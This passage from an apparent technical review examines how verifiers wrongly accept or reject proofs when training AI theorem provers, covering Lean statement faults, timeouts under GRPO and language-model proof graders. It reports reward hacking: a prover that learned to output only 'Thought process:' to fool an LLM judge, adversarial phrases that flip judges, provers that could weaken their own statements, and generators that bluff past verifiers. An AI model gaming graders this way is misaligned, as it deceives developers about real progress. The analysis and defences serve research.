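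The test is harsher than the practical task in one respect, because the model had to name the right kind of error. If it flagged a real fault but put it in the wrong category, that counted as a false alarm. A developer who only wants to know whether to discard a statement wouldn't care about the category. The scores also varied a lot with the kind of error. Both models were fairly good at noticing missing hypotheses and mismatched definitions, but did badly when the Lean text misrepresented the problem instead of leaving something out. GPT-5.2 did even worse at noticing faults in the original problem.

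Newer models are probably better at this, though the evidence is thin. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to compare two passages of a long mathematical paper by OpenAI with the corresponding Lean code. It found real discrepancies in both, taking about three minutes for each, where a specialist would take far longer. But the prompts had told the model that the user was worried about the translation, and two successes of this kind don't show how often it would object to a faithful one.

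### Does an unfaithful statement harm training?

An unfaithful statement is plainly a fault in a benchmark, but less clearly one in training data. Google DeepMind researchers trained AlphaProof, a Lean prover, on many millions of machine-translated statements, and argue that a mistranslated problem can still teach the system to prove things. The formal statement is still mathematics, and the kernel still checks proofs of it correctly. If the prover's job is to prove whatever Lean statement it receives, that statement doesn't need to match a textbook problem.

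This argument fits many of the faults above. The triangle inequality without its equality case is still a good exercise. So is the false statement about M and N, provided that the prover may also try to disprove it, as AlphaProof could. It would then have to find that 2 belongs to M but not to N. A system rewarded only for proving statements would just waste attempts on this one.

Vacuous theorems are harder to defend. The prover earns a full reward for a proof that has nothing to do with the subject of the problem. If only one attempt in a group finds the contradiction in the hypotheses, GRPO gives it a large advantage, so the prover learns to look for such contradictions. This is a legitimate skill, and on a sound theorem the search fails but takes little compute. Still, it takes training time away from combinatorics, and developers who see the success rate rise may think that the prover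 is getting better at combinatorics.

Faulty statements also make up a larger share of the rewards than of the data. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the translated statements are vacuous or trivially easy, and that the prover solves 90% of those but only 10% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it then proves 45 faulty ones and 95 faithful ones, so nearly a third of the solved theorems are faulty. In expert iteration, those proofs become the next training set. Leanabell-Prover-V2 selects theorems of middling difficulty, which removes false statements and most trivial ones. A vacuous theorem would still pass that filter if its contradiction were moderately hard to find.

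AlphaProof's argument also depends on someone else having written the statement. If the same system translates the problem and proves it, and is rewarded when Lean accepts the result, it can earn reward more easily by making the statement easier, for example by dropping a hard hypothesis or adding a contradictory one, than by solving the original problem. Unfaithful translation then becomes a systematic error in the full sense, because the model can learn to produce it.

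The audit measured test scores, so it can't show how much translation errors matter in training. A direct test would be to train one prover on raw translations and another on repaired ones, then evaluate both on statements that people had checked. Until someone reports such a comparison, the AlphaProof paper's position seems reasonable for a prover that works on given statements and can also disprove them, but it is much weaker for a system rewarded for solving problems stated in ordinary language.

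### Problem 124 and the Navier–Stokes prize

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which volunteers and AI systems have been translating into Lean. Problem 124 is about when every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 in certain bases. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version without human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than the one Erdős intended and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof. They mention similar faults elsewhere in the collection, such as a condition that required m to be nonzero when it should have required this of n. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the statement, but in a training run the proof would just be rewarded.

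In the Navier–Stokes case, the dispute is about the original problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether a smooth flow can break down, with its velocity growing without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement, written in 2000, gives four options for winning the prize. A solver can prove either that a flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it (options A and B) or that a flow can break down, with an outside force allowed (options C and D).

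OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its models had proved C and D, and it published Lean code with the proof. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) restate the main theorem in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*: for any viscosity, some smooth force confined to a bounded region makes the velocity of a fluid initially at rest unbounded as time approaches 1, while the total kinetic energy stays finite.

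Options A and C could both be true. The opposite of A is that a flow can break down with no force. Option C lets the solver design a force, which makes it easier to prove, but a proof of C leaves A open. Most specialists cared about the version without a force. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, though he agreed that the prize problem is settled. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach with a force, defended it by arguing that every real fluid is subject to some outside force.

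Howlett also says that OpenAI's method can never answer the question without a force, citing the paper by Constantin and colleagues. But their theorem covers only solutions that share two features of OpenAI's construction. The averaged flow stays within certain limits on how fast it may grow, and the flow is perfectly symmetric around an axis in a shrinking core. If the force in such a solution were zero, or were real analytic (so that its values in any small region determine it everywhere), the symmetry would spread from the core to the whole surrounding region, and a symmetric flow within those limits can't break down. A construction without those features might still work. Constantin and colleagues also say they haven't verified OpenAI's proof.

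De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview in Portuguese, that members of the Lean community ran the proof through their own checkers and that it passed. Nobody in this dispute blames the kernel. The problem is the gap between option C and what most specialists wanted to know, which has existed since 2000. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned options A to D to separate groups of agents. A search like that will tend to succeed first on the easiest option, and if the reward is for solving any of the four, it doesn't reflect that specialists care more about two of the others.

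The theorem is one of the four that the Clay Institute asked for, but by the standard of most people working on the equations, it answers an easier question. Whether this counts as a wrong acceptance depends on whose intention is the standard. Developers of training sets face the same choice, usually without an official text to consult.

Tools such as comparator can confirm that a proof establishes a trusted statement, but a person still has to write that statement correctly. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the ordinary lemmas in a preprint. Many people will examine the Lean version of a famous conjecture. Another participant, Elliot Glazer, thought that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had already received thorough scrutiny. For an ordinary lemma, Chow thought it very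 hard for an average referee to make sure that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. Training sets consist almost entirely of ordinary statements.

The Lean *proof* can differ from the written one too, even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis and his co-authors found such differences in OpenAI's paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, because it uses a cruder method to make an infinite sum converge, so it proves less than the paper claims. For another bound, the Lean code has a different inequality and a different argument. Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be true, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the written proof. According to Hindustan Times'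 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

People therefore need to check the written proof separately, and it is hard to read. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript to be correct but had learned little from it. Lei and Ren have since completed a more readable account in two papers, the second of which is *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). Their account is better evidence for the written argument than the Lean code is.

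Bastounis and colleagues give a much smaller example of the same gap. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A harness that graded written proofs by translating them into Lean and checking whether the code compiled would have rewarded the wrong proof.

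## Correct proofs that are rejected

A verifier can also reject a correct proof of the right statement. The kernel is rarely the cause. Before the kernel can accept a proof, the harness has to find it in the model's output, load a suitable version of the library and finish the check within its time and memory limits. If any of these steps fails, the proof usually gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong proof.

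### Where correct proofs get lost

Harnesses need time limits because some tactics can search for hours, and a training step has to wait for the slowest check in its batch. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a pool of Lean workers that checks proofs in batches of 256. Increasing the pool from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, but increasing it to 96 added less than 1%, probably because a few slow proofs held up each batch. That system allows 60 seconds per proof, four times the limit in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*.

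A time limit is also more likely to reject correct proofs if it includes the time spent importing Mathlib. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that importing Mathlib takes most of the checking time, and that keeping it loaded between proofs saves about 10 seconds per check. On similar hardware, a harness that reloads Mathlib for every proof and counts the loading time towards a 15-second limit leaves only about 5 seconds to check the proof itself.

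A time limit in seconds makes the verdict depend on the machine, since a proof that takes 14 seconds on an idle processor may take 17 on a busy one. Lean's built-in limit counts memory allocations instead, so it doesn't vary with the load. If memory runs out, the operating system may kill the process, and the harness then gets no verdict.

Changes to Lean and Mathlib can also cause correct proofs to be rejected. A prover that learned its lemma names from last year's Mathlib will cite some that no longer exist. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that benchmarks can stop compiling within months of their release. They also describe a theorem about perfect sets whose first Lean version spelled out the definition because Mathlib had none, while a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but in Lean a proof of the first doesn't prove the second until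 someone proves that the definitions agree. Developers can avoid these failures by staying on one version, but then they miss fixes for soundness bugs. Upgrading lowers a and may raise b until the prover has learned the new names.

Harness scripts can also misread the model's output. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) used the Kimina Lean Server, which takes a complete Lean proof as text and returns success or failure, any error messages and whether the proof uses `sorry`. A separate script must extract the proof from the model's answer, which may also contain an explanation and an abandoned draft. If the script extracts the draft instead, Lean rejects it and never checks the finished proof. A harness that searches the text for the word `sorry` will also reject a complete proof if it contains the comment "no sorry needed".

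Some correct proofs fail because of deliberate restrictions, which make sense as a defence against cheating. Comparator, for example, rejects any proof that uses `native_decide`, even a correct one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a grader that restricts syntax, forbids certain axioms and requires proofs of several helper statements as well as the main one. A submission that proved the main statement another way and skipped a helper would fail.

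We found no measured value of b for a Lean training or evaluation server, though some developer's technical report may contain one. Developers could easily measure part of b by rerunning a sample of the timed-out attempts with a much longer time limit and counting how many pass.

### What a time limit teaches

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to such a measurement. It compares training runs with time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst prover, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and so received no reward. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, and 15 gave the best overall balance.

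The paper hypothesizes that a short time limit keeps long, complicated proofs from being rewarded, so the prover learns to write concise ones, which are also less likely to contain mistakes. This is plausible for the provers in the experiment, which write Lean code without any reasoning in English. But the differences in results between the longer limits may be partly noise, and if the final test also had a time limit, a prover trained to write quick proofs would have had an advantage.

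A time limit also favours some tactics over others. `omega` usually settles a small problem in linear arithmetic quickly. `nlinarith`, which multiplies known inequalities together to look for a combination that proves the goal, can be fast on one problem and run out of time on a slightly larger one. `decide` slows down as the computation grows. A tight limit therefore encourages a prover to break a hard inequality into small steps, which is good practice, but also to avoid theorems whose only known proofs are long computations.

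### Statements with no proof to find

Rejected attempts at a false statement don't count towards b, but in the training logs the statement looks just like a true theorem whose proofs always time out. In both cases the prover gets a long run of zero rewards and learns nothing.

Developers can sort out many of these cases by also trying to prove the negation. A theorem with variables claims something about all their values, so a single counterexample proves its negation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a suitable case in ProverBench. The problem gives a formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but the source had swapped two variables. The Lean version also forgets to say that u stands for y − 2x. Trying small numbers is enough to refute it:

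```lean
example : ¬ ∀ (x y u : ℤ) (n : ℕ),
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4*x*y →
    x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n := by
  intro h
  have := h 0 1 0 0 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at this
```

The second-to-last line sets x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0. These values satisfy the equation, but the formula becomes 0 = 1, and the last line derives the contradiction.

A developer can run a search for proofs of the statements' negations once before training, and drop every statement whose negation it proves. AlphaProof instead tried to disprove statements during training, so it could learn from false ones too. Both approaches use computing time on negations that turn out to be false.

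The method doesn't catch vacuous theorems, since their negations are false. Finding those requires trying to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone. The method also leaves some statements that the prover can neither prove nor disprove. Some of these are true but very hard to prove, some are false with counterexamples that are hard to find, and a few may be independent of Lean's axioms. Filtering by success rate, as Leanabell-Prover-V2 does, removes all of these. That saves computing time, but it also removes hard theorems that a better prover could learn from, along with any theorems whose correct proofs the harness always rejects.

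### One correct proof among 32

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a single wrong rejection can erase everything a group had to offer. Take a group of 32 attempts at one theorem, exactly one of them correct. Suppose the verifier never accepts a wrong proof but rejects correct ones at random with b = 0.2. There are two possible outcomes:

| Verdict on the correct proof | Chance | Its advantage | Advantage of each wrong proof |
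|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.8 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the mean reward is 1/32, or 0.031, and the standard deviation is 0.174, so the correct proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174 = 5.57. In the second row all 32 rewards are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula would divide zero by zero. In practice developers add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The reward part of the gradient is then zero, and the computing time for 32 attempts and 32 checks is wasted. On average the correct proof's advantage is 0.8 × 5.57 = 4.45.

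In real training, the number of correct attempts varies. If each attempt has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct, 36% of groups contain no correct proof. With b = 0.2, each attempt's chance of producing an accepted proof falls to 1 in 40, and 44% of groups give no signal.

With two correct proofs in the group, the verifier has only a 4% chance of rejecting both, but a 32% chance of accepting one and rejecting the other. The rejected proof then has an advantage of −0.18, so training pushes the model slightly away from a correct proof, which couldn't happen when there was only one. The effect is larger on an easy theorem. If all 32 attempts are correct, a perfect verifier gives no signal, but one with b = 0.2 typically rejects about six of them, each with an advantage of about −2.

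All of this assumes that the errors are random. An average b of 0.2 could also mean that one theorem in five has only slow proofs, which always time out, while correct proofs of the other theorems are always accepted. More attempts eventually make up for random rejections, but they don't help with the theorems that have only slow proofs.

Evidence from outside theorem proving suggests that wrong rejections cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In another study, wrong rejections were correlated among eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. If Lean harnesses behave similarly, wrong rejections occur mostly in groups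 of attempts that contain only one or two correct proofs.

### Converting the 38% figure

The best-known measurement of wrong rejections covers final answers to maths problems, not proofs. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and a rule-based program compared the answers with the reference answers. The program rejected 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two language models rechecked the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A person read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. The most common causes of wrong rejections were words in the answer, formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

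The paper's abstract wrongly calls this a share of all responses. To get b, one has to divide the 87,000 by the number of correct answers, including those that the program accepted. If R is the share of all answers that the program rejects, s is the share of those rejections that are mistakes, and the program accepts no wrong answers, then

b = sR / (sR + 1 − R).

Assume exactly a million answers, and that the program accepted all but the 226,000. Then R = 0.226, and b = 87,000 / (87,000 + 774,000), or about 10%. The result depends heavily on R, as the following table shows with s fixed at 38.5%:

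| Share of answers rejected (R) | Share of correct answers rejected (b) |
|---|---|
| 22.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 80% | 61% |

The true figure for this experiment is probably a little above 10%, because some answers weren't in the required format and belong in neither group. If there were 100,000 such answers, b would be 11.4%. Rates in other studies are similar. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, so b is 7% to 14%. On general science questions, b rises to between 42% and 65%.

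None of these rates should be carried over to Lean. Answer checkers go wrong mainly because they compare an answer with a reference and don't recognise the same answer written differently. Lean doesn't use a reference proof, and it accepts any valid proof of the statement.

The effect on training groups is more relevant because it comes from GRPO. Xu and colleagues trained models on hard problems in groups of eight attempts. Early in training, the rules found no correct answer in 50% of the groups and the language models found none in 35%, so almost a third of the groups that the rules marked entirely wrong contained a correct answer.

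### Appeals and their price

One remedy is to have a second verifier recheck rejected attempts. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to check only the answers that the rules reject. Using it added 6% to the cost of training. Rewards from the rules and TinyV together raised one model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark the researchers had built from hard-to-check answers. They had also chosen training problems where the rules were known to make mistakes.

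Cai and colleagues had less success with the same model. They sent it a random 10% of the rejections, and it overturned about 23% of those in one run. When these appeals were the only addition, three of their four models did worse than with the rules alone. The smallest model's average score fell from 31.6% to 30.1%. Appeals did help when they also used them to estimate b and correct the gradient. The training data may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues used a collection that Xu and colleagues describe as having easily checked answers, so there should have been few wrong rejections to find, and many of the answers accepted on appeal may have been wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's rate of wrong acceptances is unreported.

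A second verifier that rechecks every rejection can only add acceptances, so a can't fall and will usually rise. In the earlier made-up example of 1,000 attempts, the first verifier rejected 20 correct proofs and 760 wrong ones. Suppose the second verifier accepts 90% of those correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. It recovers 18 correct proofs and lets in 38 wrong ones. J rises from 0.85 to 0.89, so reinforcement learning gets a slightly better signal. But the share of accepted proofs that are wrong rises from 18% to 28%, which makes the training data for expert iteration worse.

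Limiting appeals to groups in which the first verifier accepted nothing is risky when the second verifier is a model, even though these groups could benefit most. If all 32 attempts in a group are wrong and the model accepts 5% of wrong proofs at random, there is an 81% chance that it accepts at least one. When it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that wrong proof the full advantage of 5.57.

A safer option for Lean harnesses is to use Lean itself, with more time, as the second verifier. The 64-worker pool already gives every timed-out proof a second attempt, and in the Riemann Hypothesis check lean4lean accepted five modules only after Sutherland raised its step limit. A higher limit doesn't weaken the check, though a rerun can still accept a bad proof if the checker has a bug or a loophole. The main drawback is the extra computing time, which a harness can limit by rerunning only the timeouts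 in groups where no proof passed.

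## Language models as graders of written proofs

No kernel can check a proof written in English, and a model that translates it into Lean may correct the proof's mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra Ultra did with the wrong factorisation. Developers who want to reward the written argument itself therefore use a second language model as the verifier.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid, though checking only the answer takes less work. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but this method almost always fails. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad competitors read models' solutions to problems with a final answer. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Many proof problems also have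 no final answer to check.

Written proofs leave out steps, so a grader, unlike a kernel, also has to decide which omissions are acceptable. This means a and b depend on the marking standard as well as on the grader. Experts disagree too. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded solutions to 43 research-level questions. Some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed, and marked the solution wrong.

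### Three designs

In the simplest design, one model reads the proof once and grades it against a marking scheme. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes one such grader, ProofAutoGrader, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro marks a proof using the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. A training harness could then accept only proofs with full marks. ProofAutoGrader sometimes misses high-level logical errors and sometimes marks unusual but correct solutions too low. The design also needs a reference solution for every problem, which rules out open problems and makes large training sets expensive.

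A second design needs no reference solution. The harness runs the grader many times and rejects the proof if any run reports a flaw. This suits mathematics, where one fatal error is enough to sink a proof. To see the drawback, suppose that each run has a 10% chance of noticing the flaw in a certain wrong proof, and a 2% chance of inventing a flaw in a certain correct one. If the runs err independently, these made-up rates give:

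| Runs | Chance of accepting the wrong proof | Chance of rejecting the correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 8 | 43% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 73% |

If a proof must pass all 64 runs, the wrong proof is almost always rejected, but so are most correct ones. A majority vote would accept the correct proof, but it would also accept the wrong one, because only about one run in ten detects the flaw.

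The third design checks each criticism before acting on it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. A generator writes proofs, a verifier scores each proof and lists its flaws, and a meta-verifier checks whether those flaws are real.

DeepSeek trained the verifier first. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. If the experts scored a proof s and the verifier scored it s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output followed the required format.

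This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof the right score earns the full reward even if the flaws it lists don't exist. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict those scores. The verifier's reward then became

R = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the meta-verifier's score for the criticism and the format term is 1 or 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality marks itself, so they are weaker evidence than marks from experts would be.

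The generator writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward, if the format is right, is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. The table shows three cases, with m set to 1:

| Verifier's finding | Generator's claim | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw (s = 1) | No flaw (s′ = 1) | 1.00 |
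| Fatal flaw (s = 0) | Fatal flaw (s′ = 0) | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw (s = 0) | No flaw (s′ = 1) | 0 |

The generator earns a higher reward for admitting failure than for bluffing, which is useful because models rarely admit failure. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model said it couldn't solve the problem. But every term in the generator's reward comes from another model, so a wrong proof that the verifier accepts can earn the full 1.00, including the 0.24 meant for honest self-assessment.

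As the generator improved, DeepSeek needed scores for harder proofs and automated the labelling. The verifier writes several analyses of each proof. If an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and it counts if most of the checks confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1. DeepSeek sends the remaining proofs to experts or discards them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they don't give a figure.

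### Error rates against human experts

The clearest way to separate a from b is to use the data from Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators marked all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was. The published scores for each grader are two different averages of its acceptance rate for correct solutions and its rejection rate for flawed ones. Working backwards from these averages gives 42 correct solutions, 158 flawed ones and the following rates:

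| Grader | Flawed solutions accepted (a) | Correct solutions rejected (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 19.0% | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.3% | 11.9% | 0.68 |
| o3 | 24.1% | 9.5% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 2.4% | 0.18 |

The weaker graders err mainly by accepting flawed solutions. GPT-4.1 accepted 167 of the 200 solutions, and 126 of those were flawed. Even GPT-5 accepted 10 flawed solutions along with 36 correct ones, so 22% of what it accepted was wrong. The values of b are less certain because they rest on only 42 correct solutions, and GPT-5's true value of b could plausibly be from 7% to 28%.

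Some of the missed flaws are mistakes that students also make. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two expressions as identical after showing only that they agree at a single point. The annotators caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step.

Some language models graded proofs well on the Open Proof Corpus, which contains 5,062 model-written proofs, mostly of high-school competition problems. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3% of the time in a single pass, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, which is worse than rejecting every proof, since 64% were wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't determine a and b. GPT-5 could have rejected 30% of correct proofs and accepted no wrong ones, accepted 17% of wrong proofs and rejected no correct ones, or fallen anywhere in between.

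Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models grade about as well as people do. When two of their human judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which suggests that each judge was wrong on about 5% of proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the judges 89.3% of the time, so it was wrong on about 6% if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. The conclusion therefore looks fair for GPT-5 on problems of this level, but not for most of the other models.

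Grading proofs on a finer scale is much harder. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* describes IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions that experts sorted into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect, with roughly equal numbers of each. The models saw only the problem and the solution. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. This accuracy can't be converted directly into a and b, because calling an incorrect solution "partial" counts as a mistake on the benchmark but wouldn't affect a strict pass-or-fail reward.

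The same paper reports a correlation of 0.93 or higher between ProofAutoGrader's marks and those of experts. This is compatible with the 54.0% figure because the correlation compares average scores for 14 models, each over 30 problems, so many errors on individual proofs cancel out. ProofAutoGrader also had reference solutions and grading guidelines. A high correlation of averages is enough for ranking models on a benchmark. It is much weaker evidence that a grader is suitable for training, because GRPO turns the grade of each proof into an advantage, and because a grader that overscored every model by the same amount would still correlate perfectly with experts.

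### Stock phrases that earned a reward

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues described a training run in which the model stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these openings even though it compared each response with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:" by the end of the run.

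Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty replies on twelve judges, using five sets of questions. Four of the replies were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was wrong. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
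|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The paper's rates for opening phrases range from zero to over 90%. Two other figures in its text, 35% and 66.8%, are easy to mistake for that range. The text gives 35% as GPT-4o's highest rate for replies made only of punctuation, but the nearest figure in the detailed results, 35.9%, is for a blank space. The 66.8% is the rate at which General-Verifier, a specialised judge, accepted a blank space on one set of maths problems, and it also happens to be Qwen2.5-72B's average.

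All of these judges were checking final answers, so the rates don't carry over to proof graders, which have to discuss the steps of an argument. Still, asking a judge to reason before its verdict was not a reliable defence. When Zhao and colleagues combined this with a majority vote over five runs, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

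Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average, and it agreed with human verdicts on ordinary answers as closely as GPT-4o did.

Later judges still fail when somebody searches for new phrases. In a more recent study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers found words that flipped judges' verdicts, then retrained the judges to resist them. A new search found other words that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The judges were based on the open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the study doesn't show how well the newest commercial models would resist such a search.

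### Training the prover and the grader together

If the grader never changes, the prover has the whole training run to find the grader's weaknesses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which wrong acceptances that a model could learn to trigger stalled its progress or destroyed its ability. Retraining the grader on the prover's latest proofs is a sensible response, but it creates new problems.

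One problem is that the generator and verifier can share blind spots. In DeepSeek's system, each round's generator starts from the verifier's weights, and from the second round the verifier starts from a model that combines both roles. If both miss the same kind of error, the generator won't correct it and the verifier won't penalise it. If no analysis reports the flaw, automatic labelling gives the proof a label of 1, and the proof becomes a training example that teaches the next verifier to accept the same mistake.

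There is some evidence that models are worse at judging their own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues compared four models, and three of them were least accurate on their own proofs. For o3, accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and 83.1% on the whole test set. Part of the reason may be that some models make mistakes that are hard for any grader to see. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions.

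Bringing in graders from other companies helps less than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes.

The grader's error rates also change as the prover improves. In another study they review, a model judging solutions without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, so a was 0.32 for the weak generators and 0.83 for the strong ones. The study compared different generators rather than following one through training, but a could rise in the same way as a prover gets better at writing plausible arguments. A value of a measured before training may therefore be far too low by the end.

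Updating the verifier changes how proofs are scored, so rewards from different rounds are not directly comparable. If the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 between two rounds, the proofs may be better, or the new verifier may be more lenient. Developers can tell which by having the old and new verifiers grade the same expert-marked proofs, as long as some of those proofs come from the current generator.

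Grades can also rise faster than the proofs improve. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used GRPO to train a model against a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Much of the gain had therefore come from wording. In a study of answer checking, the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from true accuracy after about 450 training steps.

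The same suspicion applies to some of DeepSeek's results. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scores rose as the generator revised its proofs up to seven times, but DeepSeek's own final verifier assigned those scores. The generator had trained against versions of that verifier, so the scores could have risen because the proofs improved, because their wording suited the verifier better, or both.

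A prover with fixed weights can still adapt to a grader if it keeps revising its proofs in response to feedback. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) raises this possibility for its own system, which uses unmodified commercial models. Olympiad medallists and mathematicians graded two full runs to check the automatic marks, and the paper suggests treating any gap between the human and automatic marks as a possible sign that the prover exploited the grader.

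### Is checking easier than proving?

The usual reply to these worries is that checking a proof is easier than finding one. A grader needs to find only one serious flaw to reject a proof, and it can use as much computing time as its developers will pay for. Shao and colleagues add that confirming a reported flaw is easier than discovering it, so the meta-verifier has the easiest of the three tasks. If this is right, developers can keep the grader ahead of the prover by giving the grader more compute.

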